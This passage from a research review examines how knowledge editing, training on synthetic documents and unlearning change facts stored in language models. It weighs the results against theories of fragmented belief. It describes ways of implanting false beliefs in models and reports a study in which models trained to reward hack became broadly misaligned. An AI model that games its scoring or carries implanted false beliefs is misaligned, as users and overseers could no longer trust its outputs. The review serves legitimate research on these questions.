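Researchers can edit a model by finding the parameters that seem to produce a fact and overwriting them, so that the model outputs, for example, that the capital of France is Rome. They can also train the model further on thousands of documents written as if the new fact were true. Or they can put the new fact in the prompt, which doesn't change the parameters or affect the next conversation.

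In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared all three methods by giving a 70-billion-parameter model 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and training on 40,000 documents affected the model's answers to tasks like these, though less for the most absurd facts. Editing mostly didn't affect them. When a second model argued against the false fact for four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the model trained on documents usually defended it.

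A model can therefore use a new fact in contexts very different from the documents it learned the fact from. To find out why, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents the same but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the fact when answering distantly related ones. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that varied documents put copies of the fact into more fragments. But none of the documents resembled a request to program an oven, so the model must also have been able to use the fact in a kind of context that the documents didn't cover.

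One case does look like fragmentation. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely we are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the same model what was false in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law. The old and new laws could be in separate stores, but a model with both in one store could also give these answers, because the question implies that something in the text is false and the law of gravity is the obvious candidate. Models trained on more plausible false facts typically failed to find the mistake.

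A model can also say one thing while an older association still affects what it learns. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but when later training taught them to do it, they still became broadly misaligned, as other models do when they learn to cheat. Jose and Stastny found that training on documents could steer later learning predictably when it added a new association, but not when it had to override an old one. The old association had apparently survived, though it could have been in the same store as the new one.

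### How far a change reaches

In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) measured in more detail how widely models apply new facts. They used 12 methods to update five models (of 4 or 8 billion parameters) with 283 recent findings about cancer treatments. A typical finding is that one combination of drugs works less well than another for some patients with colon cancer. The researchers asked the models about each finding in the original wording, in different words, and with the two treatments in reverse order. They also asked for an open-ended comparison and for a treatment recommendation that should take the finding into account.

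The table shows the percentage-point gains from further training and from MEMOIR, a method that stores edits in an added memory. The spread score is each gain divided by the gain on the original question.

| Question | Further training | Spread score | MEMOIR | Spread score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | +49 | | +60 | |
| Different wording | +36 | 0.73 | +51 | 0.85 |
| Treatments in reverse order | +19 | 0.39 | +14 | 0.23 |
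| Open-ended comparison | about 0 | about 0 | −1 | about 0 |
| Treatment recommendation | about 0 | about 0 | −2 | about 0 |

With the right evidence in the prompt, the models gained roughly 20 to 50 points on every kind of question, which shows that they were able to do the harder tasks. After further training, they had learned the finding in some form but didn't use it.

Locality predicts that a change will reach everything in one fragment and nothing outside it, but these scores fall off gradually. However, they are averages, so a score of 0.39 could mean that every finding transferred a little or that 39 per cent of them transferred completely. Scores for individual findings would distinguish these cases. The last two questions also require the model to infer something from the finding, so a low score on them may reflect a failure to make that inference.

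Edited models have particular trouble with inference. Suppose an edit tells a model that Ana lives in Lyon. The model should then be able to name the river that runs through Ana's city and, if it knows that Ana is Ben's sister, say where Ben's sister lives. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for questions like these after 100 single edits with a method called AlphaEdit. The models always answered correctly when the question only used another name for the subject. They correctly answered 48 per cent of the questions like the one about the river, and none like the one about Ben's sister. On other logical consequences of the edits, they scored 21 per cent. Even these scores may overstate how well the models infer, since *PropMEND* (2025) points out that the edit contains the exact answer to 31.9 per cent of this benchmark's questions about consequences. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical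 Rules* (2026) found that further training doesn't avoid the problem either, with very low scores on related facts.

Part of the explanation may be where in the network the edit is made, since a fact written into a late layer may become available too late for the next step of the reasoning. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes writing the same fact into several layers, which raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, from about 16 per cent to about 32. This shows how copies could be useful, but the researchers put the copies there, and none of them is in a closed fragment.

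Changing a fact in one format may also leave it unchanged in another, as Elhelo and colleagues warn. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this in diffusion models, which fill in a passage gradually instead of writing it word by word. After edits made with statements, an improved method corrected fewer than half of the previously wrong answers to questions, even counting answers that were only partly right. It corrected 44.6 per cent in one case and 32.5 per cent in another.

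### Changes that reach too far

Thede and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the two methods that overwrite chosen parameters, substantially damaged what the models knew about other cancers, as well as their general abilities. On the open-ended comparisons, scores fell by as much as 59 points. Further training did less damage, lowering measures of the models' general behaviour by 3.5 to 5.6 per cent. So the same change can fail to update a closely related conclusion and still disrupt an unrelated skill. This suggests that the edits affect parameters with many uses, and it is hard to see how a boundary around a fragment would produce that pattern. An edit's failure to reach a fact's consequences is therefore weaker evidence of separate stores than it would be if edits left everything else alone.

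Editing methods that add a separate memory to the model mostly left other facts unchanged. One of them, GRACE, raised scores by 46 points on the original question but by only half a point when researchers reworded it. The edit behaves much like a belief fragment that only one question activates, but only because GRACE's designers stored it separately.

Later updates can also undo earlier ones. As the researchers added new findings, further training lost 20 to 30 points of its gains on earlier ones, and MEMOIR lost 32 of the 48 points it had gained. GRACE lost nothing, but it had gained only 11 points in this test. Separate storage therefore protects facts from later changes, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum would expect, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce much separate storage.

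### When the old answer comes back

An edited model may return to its old answer when the prompt mentions that answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to say that Donald Trump is president of the United States. It completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but goes back to Joe Biden if the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" With two editing methods, an 8-billion-parameter model gave the old answer in over 70 per cent of cases when the prompt began with a short encyclopedia summary about that answer. The researchers had selected facts for which edited models reverted, so this figure isn't the overall failure rate.

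They traced part of the effect to attention heads in late layers, which the edits had not changed. When they switched off the most important of these heads, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57 to 36 per cent in one test, while that of the new answer rose from 16 to 21 per cent. The heads could contain a second copy of the old fact, or they might have copied the old answer from the prompt, since every one of these prompts included it. Prompts that mention a third person would help to distinguish the two explanations. If "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?" made the model answer "Angela Merkel" just as often, a stored copy would not be needed to explain the effect.

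Experiments on unlearning, which means training a model to lose a fact, offer a closer comparison with ABA renewal, in which an animal's extinguished response returns in the room where the animal first learned it. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, happened to run a very similar experiment. They trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. The models could then answer most questions about the other half, who had appeared only in biographies. Next, the researchers trained the models to give wrong answers to questions about some of these people. Accuracy on those questions fell below 20 per cent, but the models could still complete many of the same facts in biographies, and larger models retained more of them.

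As with the animals, the model could have had one copy of each fact for biographies and another for questions, with unlearning erasing only the second. A single copy could also produce this result, as another part of the experiment shows. Instead of penalising right answers, the researchers taught some models to answer "I don't know". These models still completed the biographies with at least 98 per cent accuracy. We have no more reason to think that they lost one of two copies of each fact than to think that someone who learns to say "no comment" to reporters has lost one of two copies of a secret.

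Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, provide further evidence for suppression. They took a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and trained it to unlearn the facts about ten of them, including their full names. They then trained it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. The model recovered the missing names much more readily after training on the second set, although that set contained none of them.

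Training on other people's names restored the names the model had unlearned, so unlearning hadn't erased them. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard opening of the answer, "The full name of the author is", and had suppressed the name itself less. Training on other authors' names restored the opening, and the model then produced the right name. When the researchers varied the wording of the questions during unlearning, the model had to suppress the names directly, and after 50 steps of unlearning, training on other names no longer restored them.

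This differs from renewal because the animal only has to change rooms, whereas Yoon and colleagues had to train the model again. The result also goes against what we would expect if facts about a person were in one fragment. Questions about an author's birthplace should then have helped bring back the author's name, but shared phrasing did far more.

Two other studies point to suppression. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn during unlearning to stop a fact from appearing, while leaving the fact in place. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that when training on unrelated material restored erased content, it did so mostly by reversing the change that had erased it. These findings don't rule out copies, but suppression, unlike the erasure of one copy, explains why a fact can return in the same format where the model seemed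 to have lost it.

### Both sides of a contradiction in one prompt

Merge predicts that two conflicting beliefs won't both survive if they are active together. A model's answer might reconcile the two sides of a contradiction even without a lasting change to the model's parameters.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, prompted an 8-billion-parameter model with false facts that conflicted with what it had learned in training, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. When the model went along with a false fact, it nearly always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, it treated the fact as its own knowledge only 9 per cent of the time. They also translated the model's intermediate activations into words, and found that words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often when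 the prompt contained a false fact. The model seems to have kept track of both the true and the false claim, and of where the false one came from. People do something similar when they remember both a false headline and its correction.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, placing before each document a prompt that stated its fact. After this, the model treated new false facts in the prompt as its own knowledge 86 per cent of the time, and the internal signs of disbelief largely disappeared. In one case it dismissed the true account as outdated, which is a kind of reconciliation. But it gave in to a sceptical user more easily than models trained on documents about that particular fact, and it didn't believe the false facts when they weren't in the prompt. A model can therefore give opposite answers in two contexts without storing both, if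 one comes from its parameters and the other from the prompt.

Models that reason before answering sometimes mention both the new claim and the one it conflicts with. Slocum and colleagues trained one such model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. In one answer, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, considered both temperatures, and settled on 450°F. More reasoning made little difference to how often the model kept its false beliefs, and it seldom reversed a conclusion. *CRANE* (2026) reports that edited models that reason about images and text also go back and forth between an edit and what they knew before, and calls this "cognitive dissonance". But nothing in these cases removes the rejected claim from the model's parameters. BeliefBank, a system from 2021, dealt with this by storing a model's answers in a separate memory, where another program could change the ones that conflicted.

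### Drifting during a conversation

A long conversation can change what a model says even if nobody gives it a new fact. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate or read about the topic, and asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated views and 40.6 per cent of its choices of action. Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9 per cent of its stated views and 40 per cent of its choices. Reading had smaller effects, the largest being a 27.2 per cent change in Grok 4's stated political views.

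When one model tried to persuade another, the second model's stated views tended to change in the first few rounds, while its actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. If the conversation activated a fragment that guided both speech and action, we would expect the two to change together. Speech and action could come from different fragments, but they are also different tasks, and a model may concede a point long before the argument affects which tool it picks. The questions were about values and politics, so the results may reflect how readily models agree with people more than what facts they store.

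### Do frequent facts resist change?

Multiple Resistance implies that facts with more copies are harder to change. Nobody can count the copies in a model, but a fact that appears more often in training has had more chances to be stored repeatedly. Krishnan and colleagues repeated some of their invented biographies ten times as often as others, in varied wordings. After unlearning through questions, one model's accuracy in completing biographies was about 20 percentage points higher for people whose biographies had been repeated more often. In a 7-billion-parameter model, real facts that appeared at least 100 times more often in the training data than others were also harder to remove.

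In the small model, training lowered accuracy on the trained questions in much the same way for frequent and rare people, but more of the frequent facts survived in other contexts. This is like the man who accepts his new address at once but later writes the old one on a form. Extra copies of the frequent facts would explain this well. If frequency had only strengthened a single memory, we might have expected accuracy on the trained questions to fall less for frequent people.

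In the larger model, however, frequent facts did resist unlearning when the researchers tested them with reworded questions. Stronger memories explain that more naturally than extra copies do. They could also explain the small model's results, if unlearning kept questions from retrieving the facts but left the stronger memories more intact. Because repetition increased both the number of exposures and the variety of wording, the experiment can't separate the effect of copies from that of strength.

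Factors other than frequency also affect how hard a fact is to change. Slocum and colleagues could predict much of their success in implanting a false fact from the probability the model had assigned it beforehand (r² was near 0.6 on most measures). *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models sometimes forget even facts they have seen more than 1,000 times, at a rate of about 5 per cent between two saved versions.

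*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) offers some support for the rival thesis, Conservatism. It arranged facts in hierarchies, from general ones at the top to specific ones at the bottom. In biology, after training with a single example, edits succeeded 42.1 per cent of the time for the most specific facts and 35.2 per cent for the most general. With 10,000 examples, the figures were 40.5 and 20.3 per cent. This is roughly what Conservatism predicts, because more depends on general facts. But it doesn't predict that facts in the middle of the hierarchy would be slightly harder to edit than those at the top, as they were. General facts may also appear more often in training text, which could make them harder to edit.
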